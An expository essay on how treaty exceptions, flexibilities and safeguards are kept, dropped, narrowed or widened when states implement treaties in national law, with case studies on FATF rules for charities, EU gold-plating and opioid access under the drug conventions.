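# Whether the exceptions and flexibilities of treaties survive their incorporation into national law

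## How does a treaty become national law, and what can be lost on the way?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Its duties fall on the states, so a treaty meant to change what companies, laboratories or individuals do must also take effect inside each national legal system. Most states do this through an implementing law, a statute or regulation that gives the treaty effect at home. Treaties that restrict an activity usually soften the restriction, for example with an exception for medicine or research, extra time for poorer countries, or confidentiality for firms under inspection. National legislators do not always include these softer clauses when they enact the restriction.

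In an invented example, a treaty requires every party to prohibit the production of a certain toxin, except for research. One party's parliament then passes an act that makes producing the toxin an offence and does not mention research. A university chemist who makes a few milligrams to test an antidote can now go to prison for work that the negotiators deliberately left outside the ban. Whether her government has broken the treaty depends on what sort of exception the negotiators wrote. That also affects whether she can rely on the treaty in court, as does the country she lives in.

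### Direct application and implementing laws

Each state's constitution determines how a treaty takes effect in national law (Binder and Brölmann, 2018, *The Law of Treaties*). The shortest route is direct application, which Jackson (1992), in *Status of Treaties in Domestic Legal Systems*, defines as treating a treaty's norms as domestic law without a further "act of transformation". American lawyers call such a treaty self-executing. The whole text, including its exceptions, becomes domestic law at once, so the chemist could in principle show the judge the relevant clause.

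Even when a treaty is part of national law, nobody in the courtroom may have read it before. A Latin American lawyer-diplomat told Jackson that many of his country's treaties, once parliament had approved them, were "locked in a cabinet and almost never looked at thereafter". The United States had a worse experience with the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a self-executing treaty under which police must tell an arrested foreigner that he may contact his consulate. Police often failed to do so, and a likely cause is that no statute plainly instructed them to. The International Court of Justice found the United States in breach over foreigners whom American courts had sentenced to death.

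Direct application also has limits when a treaty bans private conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018), some lower courts in the United States have suggested that a treaty provision cannot create criminal liability by itself, because only Congress has that power. Raustiala (1995) compared six Western countries in *The Domestication of International Commitments* and wrote more generally that a state usually needs a legislative act when a treaty regulates domestic actors other than the government. Treaties on toxins, drugs or software do this, so even a country that applies many other treaties directly will normally have to write an implementing law before the ban binds private actors such as chemists.

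Legislators can copy a treaty into national law or redraft it. New Zealand's official drafting guidance, the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Treaties and international obligations*, describes both methods. In the "force of law" method, which New Zealand rarely uses, the statute reproduces all or part of the treaty, usually in a schedule, and gives it legal force. In the most common method, the drafter works the treaty's wording into the body of the statute, either verbatim or "translated" to fit local conditions. Parliament can also leave the details to regulations or combine these methods.

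The difference between copying a treaty's text and redrafting it matters most when nobody is paying attention to the exceptions. A drafter who copies the article on the toxin keeps the words "except for research" by default, while one who writes a new text has to remember to include them. The US Congress took the copying approach when it implemented the New York Convention of 1958, on foreign arbitral awards. It directed federal courts to enforce the Convention itself, so the Convention's grounds for refusing an award became law along with the duty to enforce one.

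A legislature that redrafts a treaty as a statute can also add domestic provisions. Under a 1992 convention on salmon and similar fish in the North Pacific, each member country has three seats on a commission. The American implementing statute adds that two of the American commissioners must be citizens of Alaska and Washington. That addition is harmless, but a legislator could just as easily add a licence requirement to a research exception. Jackson accepts that transformation sometimes alters a treaty's language, but thinks the word "transformation" no longer fits if the changes are too great.

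Flexibility can also be lost, less obviously, when drafters define a treaty's ambiguous terms. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee explains that treaty language is often ambiguous because a diverse group of governments had to agree on it, and advises drafters to find the ambiguous terms and consider whether to adjust them. This is good advice for legal certainty, but an undefined term also leaves room for choice. A drafter who defines "research" as "research at a public university" removes that choice, perhaps without noticing that anyone else might have wanted it.

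When a statute brings a treaty into national law, any provision the drafter leaves out remains only in the treaty. Bracegirdle (2017), a parliamentary lawyer in New Zealand, writes that a treaty is part of domestic law there only "if, and to the extent that" a statute gives it effect.

### Four countries

The United States applies some treaties directly and implements others by statute, but for multilateral treaties it now mostly legislates. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty is domestic law only if Congress has passed an implementing statute, or if the treaty conveys an intention to be self-executing and the United States ratified it on those terms. The Senate can also prevent a treaty from being self-executing. It attached declarations to that effect to defence trade treaties with Britain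 and Australia, even though their preambles described them as self-executing. Even the extradition and tax treaties that American officials routinely call self-executing rely on statutes that Congress passed long before.

The Congressional Research Service describes an open dispute over whether an American chemist can rely on an exception that appears in a non-self-executing treaty but not in US law. Some scholars argue that a defendant may still invoke such a provision as a defense in a criminal trial, while other commentators and some courts hold that it creates no enforceable rights at all.

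In the United Kingdom she could not invoke the treaty directly. The Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy describes the British system as dualist, meaning that it treats international and national law as separate, so a treaty needs implementing legislation before anyone can rely on it domestically. According to UK Parliament's procedural guide *Scrutiny of international agreements*, new legislation covers only the parts of a treaty that require a change in British law, and the Foreign Office's practice is to have it in place before ratification, though it does not always manage this.

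If research on the toxin was already lawful under an older act, and the new offence leaves that act in force, the exception survives even though the new statute never mentions it. Comparing a treaty with one implementing statute can therefore overstate how many clauses are missing from national law. But members of parliament who see only the bill may never notice a clause that the drafter left out. British governments have defended light scrutiny of treaties on the ground that Parliament can examine the implementing legislation. A speaker criticised this argument in a House of Lords debate in March 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*.

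The Netherlands is the standard example of direct application. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, a treaty provision whose content can bind everyone becomes binding once the government publishes it, and courts must not apply a statute where doing so would conflict with it. Parliament still passes legislation when a treaty calls for criminal penalties, as it did with the Opium Act for the drug conventions.

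China's constitution contains no general rule on the effect of treaties in domestic law. China mostly writes treaty duties into its own statutes and regulations, especially in criminal and administrative matters. Some civil and commercial statutes, such as the Civil Procedure Law, give a treaty priority where the treaty and the statute differ.

These labels predict less than one might expect. Raustiala studied six countries, including the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and found wide differences, among other things in how closely they keep to a treaty's exact text. But he also found that their behaviour was more uniform than their formal rules, because informal practice and government discretion reduced the effect of those rules' differences. His evidence is three decades old and mainly concerns environmental agreements. Still, it is a reason to look at the implementing law before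 drawing conclusions from a country's constitution.

### Duties, exceptions and the room between them

Four terms describe what a treaty contains. A duty is something a state must do or forbid. The toxin treaty, for example, requires states to prohibit production of the toxin. An exception removes some conduct from a duty or prohibition, as the words "except for research" do. A flexibility is a choice the treaty leaves to the state, such as a deadline five years later for poorer parties, an optional rule, or an undefined word. A safeguard protects those who are subject to a duty. If the toxin treaty allows inspectors into laboratories, a clause requiring them to keep trade secrets confidential and a right to challenge an inspection before a judge are both safeguards.

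The phrase "except for research" is ambiguous, and the chemist's case depends on which meaning applies. It may mean that a state need not ban research, in which case the exception is permissive and the state can adopt it or leave it out. Or it may mean that a state must not ban research, in which case the exception is compulsory and leaving it out breaches the treaty. Careful negotiators avoid the ambiguity by writing "a party may exempt research" or "a party shall exempt research", but others leave the reader to infer the meaning from context.

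Duties can similarly be either minimum standards, which let a state do more than the treaty requires, or upper limits, which set the most it may do. A treaty can contain both. If it combines a minimum standard with compulsory exceptions, the state may be as strict as it likes except towards the conduct those exceptions protect.

A little notation makes the relations exact. Let *M* be the conduct that a state must ban under the treaty, *P* the conduct that it must leave free, and *B* the conduct that its national law actually bans. The state complies when *B* includes everything in *M* and nothing in *P*:

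$$M \subseteq B \quad \text{and} \quad B \cap P = \varnothing$$

A compulsory exception for research puts it in *P*, the acts that states must permit. A permissive exception only takes research out of *M*, the acts that states must ban, so each state can decide whether to ban it. Over-implementation occurs when a national law restricts more than the treaty requires, so that *B*, the acts the law bans, extends beyond *M*. It breaches the treaty only if the law bans something in *P*. Under-implementation occurs when a national law leaves part of *M* unbanned, which always breaches the treaty.

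This also shows that direct application can do little for a permissive exception. Suppose the chemist is Dutch, and the treaty provides that a state *may* exempt research. A statute that bans research does not conflict with that clause, because the clause leaves the choice to the state. The court therefore cannot set the statute aside on that basis. The chemist would have a real argument if the treaty required the exemption in sufficiently precise words.

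### Five fates of an exception

When a treaty becomes national law, an exception in it can survive, disappear, or change in one of several ways. The clauses below are invented, and all implement the same treaty on the same toxin.

| Fate | Clause in the national statute | Position of the chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "No person shall produce the toxin, except for research." | She may work. |
| Dropped | "No person shall produce the toxin." | She commits an offence. |
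| Narrowed by conditions or burdens of proof | "It is a defence for a licensed researcher to prove that she produced the toxin solely for research." | She may work if she has a licence and can prove her purpose. |
| Turned into an official's discretion | "No person shall produce the toxin unless the minister sees fit to permit it." | She may work if the minister agrees. |
| Widened | "No person shall produce the toxin, except for research or commercial use." | She may work, and so may a factory. |

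A dropped exception is the easiest change to spot, because a word search will show that it is missing. A narrowed exception is harder to spot, since the word "research" still appears in the statute. Under the hypothetical defence, the chemist must prove that she had no other purpose, whereas before the prosecutor had to prove that she had one. An honest researcher with poor records could therefore lose her case. She may also decide not to work on the antidote because of that risk, and then there will be no court case to show the clause's effect.

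Discretion is the hardest to classify from the text, because its effect depends on how the minister uses it. The same clause leaves the chemist in almost the same position as the treaty would have if the minister grants every serious application within a week, but it removes the exception, without any vote in parliament, if the minister never replies. Classifying it therefore requires knowing how many people applied, how long they waited and what reasons the minister gave for refusals.

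Widening the exceptions, by contrast, can breach the treaty. Commercial production lies inside *M*, so the invented clause that permits it is a breach. The legislator would not have breached the treaty by adding a clause that permitted only something outside the ban.

Flexibilities and safeguards can change in the same ways. A legislator drops a flexibility by bringing the ban into force at once when the treaty allowed five years, and narrows a safeguard by letting a laboratory challenge an inspection only after the inspectors have left.

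### What the Vienna Convention forbids

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules on keeping treaties. The United States never ratified it, but according to the Congressional Research Service, American courts and the executive branch generally regard it as reflecting customary international law on many matters. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify its "failure to perform a treaty".

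Article 27 has one narrow exception, set out in Article 46, for a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental internal rule on who may conclude treaties. Otherwise, a government cannot answer a complaint by pointing to its constitution, parliament or courts. If the toxin statute exempts factories, the state is in breach, even if parliament insisted on the exemption.

But the rule against using national law as a justification applies only when a state has failed to perform a treaty. If the treaty sets a minimum standard and permits, but does not require, an exception for research, a state that bans everything in *M* and research as well has performed it and has nothing to justify. Neither article mentions laws that go further than the treaty requires. The negotiators made such exceptions optional, which weakens any argument that a party that removes all of them defeats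 the balance they struck and so violates "good faith" in Article 26.

But if the treaty makes the exception compulsory or sets an upper limit on restrictions, a state that bans research breaches the treaty. Article 27 prevents the state from using its national law as an excuse, just as it does for the exempted factory. A separate treaty, on trade or human rights for instance, may also forbid a restriction that the toxin treaty allows. Even so, the claim belongs first to the other parties. The chemist benefits only if one of them pursues it, if her own legal system lets her rely on the treaty, or if a judge will interpret the statute in light of the treaty.

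In its guidance for drafters, the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee likewise warns that New Zealand must give full effect to a treaty or risk breaching its obligations, and it tells officials to choose a method that gives effect to "all relevant international obligations". Because a permissive exception is not an obligation, an official could follow that instruction exactly and still send the minister a bill that bans the toxin outright, without having any omission to report.

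## Why do states drop exceptions they may keep, and how often?

Officials drafting a bill can leave out a permissive exception without exposing the state to complaints under the treaty, but if they write an exemption too broadly, they put the state in breach. This could make them strict even if none of them opposes research.

The earlier conditions for compliance still apply, with a letter added for the excepted conduct. Let *R* be the conduct that a treaty requires states to forbid (*M* above), *L* the conduct that the national law forbids (*B* above), and *E* the excepted conduct. A state complies when

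$$R \subseteq L \quad \text{and, if the exception is compulsory,} \quad L \cap E = \varnothing$$

Suppose the invented toxin treaty covers only three activities. It requires states to ban producing toxins for weapons or for sale, but makes an exception for producing them for research.

| The national law forbids production for | If the exception is permissive | If the exception is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
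| weapons and sale | complies | complies |
| weapons, sale and research | complies | breach |
| weapons only | breach | breach |

Real conduct is harder to sort. Suppose a drafter has to decide whether to allow production of the toxin for calibrating detectors, and she puts the probability that the treaty requires a ban on it at *p*. If she allows it and is wrong, the state suffers censure that costs it *c*. If she bans it and is wrong, the country loses work that the government values at *v*, but under a permissive exception no other party can complain. Allowing the work is the better choice only if

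$$(1-p)\,v > p\,c$$

With *p* at 0.1 and *c* at 100, *v* has to exceed about 11, and a few chemists whom no minister has ever met may not be worth that much to the government. If the exception is compulsory and a wrongful ban costs the state *d* in censure, the condition becomes

$$(1-p)(v+d) > p\,c$$

With *d* also at 100, the drafter should allow the work even if the government places no value on it, since 90 is more than 10. This holds only if somebody imposes *d*. The numbers are invented and no drafter does this calculation, but most of the usual explanations for lost exceptions amount to a claim about one of its terms.

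### Six possible causes

**Reviewers who penalise only laxity.** Some treaties and standards have a body that reviews how states carry them out. If its reviewers mark a country down for gaps in a ban but never for banning too much, *c* is high and *d* is zero, whatever the text says about the exception. This explanation would be weakened if countries that face no review dropped exceptions just as often, or if governments kept their over-broad laws after reviewers began marking them down for banning too much.

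**Model laws.** A legislator who copies a template that lacks an exception will leave it out of the statute without having decided to remove it. The UN drug office, for example, has offered governments a model drug law. If countries that drafted their own statutes lost the same exceptions as countries that copied the template, the template would probably not be the cause.

A state may drop an exception because another government uses trade to pressure it, as in disputes over medicine patents. Keeping the exception can then hurt the state's trade, even when everyone agrees that the treaty allows it. This explanation is weaker if the statute was already strict before anyone demanded strictness, or if the law is equally strict in countries that the demanding state could neither reward nor hurt.

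**Organised lobbies** partly determine how much a government values the conduct an exception allows. *Customizing Europe* (Thomann 2015) compared veterinary drug rules in Austria, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Austrian farmers, who are traditionally influential and oppose restrictions, kept unusually generous access to these drugs, though with training and reporting duties. French veterinarians fiercely contested the mixing of medicated feed on farms, which French law allows but administrative hurdles make impossible in practice. The French government also considered the practice extremely unsafe, so the veterinarians may have been pressing for restrictions it already wanted. Lobbying can evidently protect an exception as well as destroy it. It does not explain cases where an exception disappears even though its beneficiaries were powerful and nobody organised against them.

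**Scarce drafting capacity.** A small ministry may have no lawyer who can say with confidence what the exception covers, which raises *p*, or nobody there may read that far into the treaty. Small and poor states should then lose more exceptions than rich ones. Germany shows that a well-staffed state can be strict for other reasons. An EU rule on veterinary drugs limits the quantity dispensed to what one treatment needs, and German law turns this into a cap of 31 days, or seven days for antibiotics. Writing the cap took more drafting than copying the rule would have. Thomann attributes the cap to a deliberate German strategy against antibiotic resistance, which the country's veterinarians supported.

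**Officials may drop exceptions because they fear blame.** An official may worry less about harm to the state than about the risk to her own career. If a criminal exploits an exemption, an inquiry will find out who approved it, but nobody will trace an undiscovered antidote to a missing exemption. Fear of blame is hard to distinguish in practice from fear of international reviewers, but it should produce strict laws even where no reviewer is watching. If officials remained just as strict after a minister had taken formal responsibility for any mistake, fear of blame would be a poor explanation.

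A government may also just want the stricter law. Thomann found that countries that habitually regulated through compulsion, as France and Germany did, often tightened vague EU rules. This possibility complicates every test of the six causes, including the one below.

### Reviewers and the rules on charities

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its Recommendation 8 concerns non-profit organisations, such as charities, which terrorists might use to raise or move money. The recommendation is not a treaty, but it has a stronger review process than many treaties. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* collects the ratings that FATF and its regional partner bodies publish for each country after peer reviews. Separate ratings cover technical compliance, meaning whether a country has put the text of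 the standards in place, and how well its measures work. Countries with serious deficiencies can be put on a public "grey list" and followed up more closely. If one-sided reviewers cause over-implementation anywhere, they should do so with Recommendation 8.

FATF revised Recommendation 8 in June 2016 to narrow the set of organisations that countries should supervise, though it had never asked them to treat every charity as a suspect. In the accompanying note, it called for measures that were "targeted and in line with the risk-based approach", meaning that scrutiny should match the risk. In the notation above, charities at little risk of terrorist abuse belong to *E*. FATF also told countries to respect human rights law in carrying out the measures, and it intended the revision to avoid undue disruption of legitimate charitable work. As written, these provisions come close to making the exception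 compulsory.

FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) reports that country assessments had not consistently considered whether measures avoided "disrupting or discouraging legitimate NPO activities". Most noted whether a country applied its measures according to risk, but not whether the measures were proportionate. It was also unclear how much this affected the relevant effectiveness rating, which seemed to depend mainly on how well a country applied financial sanctions. Assessors largely left out possible abuses linked to the standards, even when credible sources had widely reported them. A country could therefore expect a poor rating if its sanctions were weak, but harassing a charity would usually not affect its rating.

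Many national measures went much further than the standard required. FATF lists reports of intrusive supervision, restrictions on funding and bank accounts, and the forced dissolution of organisations. Some governments justified restrictive laws as "FATF compliance", and FATF accepts that some of them did so intentionally. *FATF’s Recommendation 8*, from the British security think tank the Royal United Services Institute, says that Nicaragua's government, for example, used legislation to crack down on civil society under the guise of meeting the standards. FATF also found that most countries were not yet adequately assessing the risks of their non-profit sector. In a UN questionnaire, fewer than half of the states that replied described their approach as risk-based and consistent with human rights.

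FATF found a similar imbalance in its rules on access to banking. Countries must apply enhanced measures where the risk is high, but simplified measures where it is low are optional, and the standards attach conditions and warnings to them. FATF thought that their optional status might have deterred national authorities and private firms from using them. The countries that most needed these exemptions to bring people into the banking system were underusing them. The calculation above predicts this underuse for a permissive exception, but fear of blame or scarce capacity could also explain it.

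FATF doubted that its rules were the main reason banks drop whole categories of customers. It concluded that banks were mainly worried about profitability, partly because compliance is expensive, and listed fear of supervisors among several other factors. FATF has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is still a reason not to blame every excess of caution on a reviewer.

The harder problem is that fighting illicit finance can be a pretext. RUSI's *Good Intentions* describes governments that enact overly restrictive rules under that pretence and find new ways to curtail human rights for political purposes. A government that already wants to close charities can use a bad review as an excuse. Restrictive laws would therefore follow criticism from FATF under both explanations, and timing alone cannot separate them. According to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key outcomes from the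 June 2025 FATF Plenary impacting civil society* (2025), much of the documented suppression occurs during follow-up and grey-listing. The coalition campaigns on behalf of the organisations affected, but even if it is right, a government that fears FATF's criticism and one that is hostile to charities would both act at that stage.

If reviewers began to object to excessive restrictions on charities, a government that had imposed them only to satisfy reviewers would likely relax its law, while a government hostile to charities would likely look for another justification.

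The 2016 revision relied only on better wording. When FATF (2023) announced a further revision in November 2023, it said that earlier clarifications had brought many improvements but that "serious issues remained". The new text requires countries to identify which organisations meet FATF's definition of a non-profit, assess their risks periodically, and apply focused and proportionate measures to those risks. It also makes clear that countries need not require charities to carry out customer checks as banks do. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates best practices on combating the abuse of NPOs* (2023) points out that the accompanying guidance includes, for the first time, examples of how not to implement the standard.

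In 2025 FATF went beyond wording and created a procedure for complaints that its standards are being applied too strictly. MONEYVAL's *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards* explains how the Council of Europe's review body applies it. Countries, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank can report a misapplication that disrupts legitimate non-profit work. Under FATF's own version, a member must raise the concern jointly with another member, a member of a regional body, the IMF or the World Bank. Charities cannot start the procedure themselves, which the Global NPO Coalition on FATF criticizes in *UN Special Rapporteurs call for civil society's role in FATF mechanism*. In the notation above, *d* is no longer zero, but it depends on one government being willing to report another for going too far against terrorist financing.

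Media India Group's *FATF updates standards to protect humanitarian assistance* reports that FATF's revised standards will explicitly require countries to implement the humanitarian exemptions in three UN Security Council resolutions, so that financial sanctions do not block aid.

It is too early to know whether any of this has changed national laws. Country reports testing for the updated standards began to appear only in 2025, and laws take time to amend. RUSI expected the new guidance to be "likely another cosmetic tweak". The record up to 2021 establishes that reviewers neglected excess and that many countries went too far. It is still unproven that the neglect caused the excess, and Nicaragua seems to have used the standards as a pretext rather than gone too far out of fear.

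### How often EU states go beyond a directive

Recommendation 8 was a natural place to look for lost exceptions, so it cannot show how common they are. The best available counts come from the European Union. An EU directive sets a result that member states must achieve and leaves them to write the national law, a step called transposition. Going beyond the directive's minimum is known as gold-plating. *Moving beyond (non-)compliance* (Thomann and Zhelyazkova 2017) reproduces a definition of gold-plating that includes failing to take full advantage of derogations (permitted departures from a rule), imposing a heavier burden of proof than necessary, and implementing the directive before the deadline.

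No official body counts how often states drop exceptions. Governments can flag their own stricter rules, known as gold-plating, in a database they share with the European Commission, the EU's executive, but they do not. The European Commission (2026) has instead been surveying member states about how they create and avoid gold-plating. The OECD's *Securing impact through monitoring and implementation* also finds that the risk of gold-plating often goes unchecked.

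States that go beyond a single rule are easy to count. One directive required a roadworthiness test every two years from a car's fourth year, but allowed states to start earlier or test more often. Thomann and Zhelyazkova cite a 2006 comparison of 25 countries, of which only nine had adopted the rule literally. Fourteen required an earlier first test and ten required annual tests afterwards. Stricter law was therefore the norm for this rule, although the directive expressly allowed it.

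Thomann's study of veterinary drugs covered more rules in fewer places. She compared 19 rules from three directives with the law of four countries in 2011, which gave 76 cases. She scored each national rule from 0 to 2 for added detail and from 0 to 2 for added restrictions, then summed the two scores. Germany most often made the rules stricter than necessary. The United Kingdom changed them less, and mainly to keep its own regime liberal, for instance by allowing people other than veterinarians to prescribe certain drugs. Thomann's explanations combine the flexibility of the EU rule with domestic politics and national habits of regulation. They did not account for 12 of the 51 extensively altered cases.

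But her scores are a poor measure of how often states drop exceptions. They count added detail, so a country that adds an exemption can score as high as one that removes an exemption. She also chose the sector because she expected countries to make changes there.

Thomann and Zhelyazkova corrected part of this by scoring detail and strictness separately and letting both scores go down as well as up. They examined 31 directives in 27 member states, ten on justice and home affairs (mainly asylum and migration) and 21 on the environment. Legal experts working for the Commission had already compared each directive with the national laws, provision by provision. Thomann and Zhelyazkova coded a national rule as 1 if the expert described it as more restrictive than the directive, −1 if less restrictive and 0 if neither. Each case was one provision in one state or region, with 750 cases for justice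 and home affairs and 894 for the environment.

In environmental law, 63 per cent of the national rules were more restrictive than the directive, while in justice and home affairs 74 per cent were less restrictive.

Many of the asylum provisions set a minimum of protection for migrants, so a less restrictive national law goes further than the directive requires. Bulgaria and Sweden, for example, gave adult refugees the same access to education as their own citizens, when the directive required only the same access as other foreigners. In both migration and pollution law, most of the recorded changes went in the direction that the directives allowed, and most occurred in laws that complied. This fits the logic of *R* and *L*, since states depart from the text where doing so is lawful, but it does not explain why they wanted to.

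The same study gives clear examples of dropped exceptions. A directive on waste incineration exempted certain plants from a limit on nitrogen oxides until 2007. Hungary did not transpose the exemption, so its plants had to meet the limit immediately. Another directive required penalties for carriers who transport illegal immigrants, but added that the penalties must not interfere with states' obligations towards people seeking protection. Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania and Slovenia left out that safeguard, and their penalties applied whether or not the passenger sought asylum.

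Dropping an exception can also make a law more generous to individuals when the exception served the state. For example, states could deny one form of protection to people who had committed certain crimes before arriving, but thirteen states, including France and Germany, did not adopt this option.

Outright deletion seems to be uncommon in environmental law. Thomann and Zhelyazkova found that states removed rules from those directives "only very rarely", although in 73 per cent of such cases the national law became stricter. Most of the extra strictness must therefore have come from other changes, such as new duties or wider scope. Some of these changes may have narrowed an exception without deleting it, but the coding does not distinguish them from the rest.

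These percentages don't measure the chance that an exception will disappear, because the sample contains only provisions for which an expert had commented on such changes. The experts may also have passed over minor changes. Thomann and Zhelyazkova call the set of cases "neither complete nor representative". It includes 95 environmental provisions for Italy but only seven each for Poland and Cyprus. The comparison between the two fields is more reliable than either figure alone.

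The country results do not support limited capacity as a general explanation. Among environmental laws that complied, those of Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and France were significantly stricter than those of Belgium, Latvia, Portugal and Slovenia. Both groups include richer and poorer states.

### From directives to treaties

Like many treaties, directives can combine a minimum standard with optional exceptions, and they leave a national drafter to write the text that people must obey. Raustiala's view that the domestic version of a commitment is the one that really matters for compliance applies to both.

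Few treaties have enforcement comparable to that of EU directives. The European Commission opened 370 infringement procedures in 2025 over directives that states had not transposed on time, and it can ask the EU's Court of Justice to fine those states. In the calculation above, weaker enforcement lowers *c*, which gives a state less reason to ban extra conduct as a precaution.

But the Commission also campaigns against gold-plating, which it argues harms businesses and gets the EU blamed for burdens that national governments chose. In March 2026 the heads of government committed to avoiding it, and the Commission is preparing a toolkit to help. Most treaties have no institution that objects when a party drops a permissive exception. Exceptions could survive more often in treaty law than in EU law because governments are less afraid of breaching a treaty. They could also survive less often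 because no institution defends them. We cannot tell from the EU figures which effect is larger.

The states also differ. EU members transpose directives regularly and have ministries organised for it, whereas a small country may legislate on toxins once in a generation, using a borrowed template. The EU evidence against scarce capacity as an explanation therefore has little bearing on countries outside Europe.

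A treaty's subject matter is the best guide to which EU result to use. Environmental directives restrict what private parties may do and often let states restrict more. Treaties on drugs or weapons commonly do the same, so the stricter pattern in the environmental results is the closer comparison for them. The asylum results are more relevant to treaties that guarantee rights. The environmental comparison is still imperfect, because those directives mostly regulate firms that know the rules and can lobby over them, while a criminal ban on a toxin affects a handful of researchers, some of whom will discover only after the law is in force that they needed an exception.

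## What happened to medical access under the drug treaties?

Cancer patients, like toxin researchers, are unlikely to lobby over a draft criminal statute, but many of them need morphine, which the drug treaties restrict. Morphine relieves severe pain but is addictive. The main treaty is the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), which replaced a series of older opium and narcotics agreements. It aims to prevent the abuse of drugs such as morphine, cocaine and cannabis, and to ensure that enough of them are available for medical use.

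### Two aims of unequal weight

The parties put the medical aim in the preamble, where they recognise that narcotic drugs are "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering" and that states must make adequate provision for their supply. A preamble explains why the parties made a treaty, and lawyers use it to interpret the articles, but it does not normally impose duties of its own.

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs sets out its control duties in the articles themselves. Under Article 4, parties "shall" pass the laws needed to limit drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". Article 33 forbids them to permit possession without legal authority, and Article 36 requires them to punish violations, with prison for serious ones. Article 4 mentions medical use only to mark what the prohibition doesn't cover, so a state can meet the limit whether it licenses one hospital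 to stock morphine or supplies every village clinic.

Article 39 weakens the medical aim further. It allows a party to adopt control measures "more strict or severe" than those in the Convention, regardless of the treaty's other provisions. This makes the medical exception look largely optional.

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which supervises the treaty, disagrees and holds that the conventions oblige governments to close the gap in medical supply. One argument for its view is that refusing to supply a medicine is not a "measure of control", so Article 39 does not cover it. This is plausible for an outright ban on morphine, but much less so for licences, dose limits and special prescription forms, which are plainly control measures and can keep morphine from patients just as effectively.

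The negotiators also foresaw that a government might end treatment with a particular drug. Article 2 requires each party to prohibit even medical use of the drugs in Schedule IV, which include heroin, if "in its opinion" this is the best way to protect public health. The ban exempts only the amounts needed for research, including supervised clinical trials.

Even if the INCB is right about the law, a government that neglects medical supply has little to fear from the other parties. Its neighbours may protest about heroin smuggled across the border, but they have no comparable interest in whether its cancer patients get morphine.

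### What fifteen statutes left out

The closest study of what legislators did with the medical aim is Husain, Brown and Maurer (2013), *Do national drug control laws ensure the availability of opioids*, from the Pain and Policy Studies Group (PPSG) at the University of Wisconsin. It examined the drug statutes of 15 countries, a convenience sample of places where the group had experience and contacts and whose laws it could read in English. A statute met a criterion if it used substantially the same words or clearly expressed the main intent.

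| Criterion | Countries whose statutes met it | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that medical use of opioids is indispensable | Australia, United States | 2 |
| Makes the government responsible for adequate supply | Australia, Georgia, Uganda | 3 |
| Designates a body to carry out the drug conventions | Armenia, Australia, India, Serbia, Uganda | 5 |
| States an intention to implement the conventions | Armenia, Australia, India, Serbia, Uganda, United States, Viet Nam | 7 |

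Jamaica, Jordan, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone met none of the four criteria. Australia met them all because its statute reproduces the entire Convention word for word, a method New Zealand's drafters rarely use. Uganda's legislators wrote their own text and still made it an aim to keep essential drugs available "at all times".

A "no" in the first row does not mean that the legislator removed the medical exception, because a statute can let every doctor prescribe morphine without calling it indispensable. The first two criteria come from the preamble, and Husain and colleagues acknowledge that the Convention does not require the fourth. Only the third reflects an operative duty, in Article 17, and a government can meet that duty by decree. The study did not cover decrees, regulations, or the sections of each statute on penalties and drug classification. It did find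 that legislators seldom made the supply aim a duty of their own government. Without such a duty, a doctor asking a reluctant official to approve morphine has no provision to cite.

The clause on adequate supply was already in the preamble in 1961. Husain and colleagues mistakenly write that a 1972 amendment added it. Legislators who left the clause out of national law therefore cannot have done so because it was added too late.

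The group also had a funder with an interest in the subject. In 2010 Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid painkiller OxyContin, gave the university's cancer centre a grant to support PPSG's work. The study's case for balanced laws also rests partly on guidance that the World Health Organization announced in June 2019 it was discontinuing (WHO 2020). Neither fact undermines the counts, which anyone can check against the statutes, but both are reasons to be careful with the claim that every drug law ought to contain such clauses.

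### The UN's own template

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) is responsible for preparing model drug laws for governments. PPSG (2009) compared these models with the Convention and recommended new ones. According to Husain and colleagues' summary of that review, the UNODC models create no obligation to ensure that opioids are available for medical use, and their recommended controls are excessive.

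The model bill of 2000 lists morphine among "high-risk drugs", a term the Convention does not use. It proposes that governments forbid prescribing to "drug-dependent persons", with no provision for those who have cancer or AIDS and need opioids for pain. It also warns doctors against an "unusual or dangerous dose", although the right dose of an opioid varies from patient to patient. A model regulation of 2002 sets up a commission to coordinate all drug policy under the prime minister or the minister of justice, and does not mention the minister of health.

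A country that enacted the 2000 bill as written would therefore narrow the medical exception. Husain and colleagues did not investigate how the 15 statutes came about, so their study does not show how many countries did this. Some of the statutes are older than the models, which were published between 2000 and 2003. The American statute dates from 1970 and the Indian one from 1985, and neither makes the government responsible for supply, so the models cannot explain that omission. They may have spread an existing habit of treating drug law as police law.

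### Rules beyond the minimum

Most rules that directly obstruct a prescription are more specific than anything Husain and colleagues counted. *Access to pain treatment as a human right* lists three minimum requirements that the Single Convention sets for handling opioids: dispensers must hold a professional or special licence, the drugs may move only between authorised people or institutions, and patients need a prescription. Many countries add restrictive licences for prescribers, laborious dispensing procedures, and limits on the form and quantity of the medicine.

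Some countries kept morphine lawful but had rules that narrowed the exception for medical use. Husain and colleagues collected examples from earlier studies. Mongolia limited how much a doctor could prescribe. Romania allowed only specialists to prescribe opioids, and only for certain diagnoses. The Philippines had unreasonably severe penalties for poor record-keeping. Elsewhere, prescriptions expired so soon, or the official forms were so hard to obtain, that patients might go without the drug.

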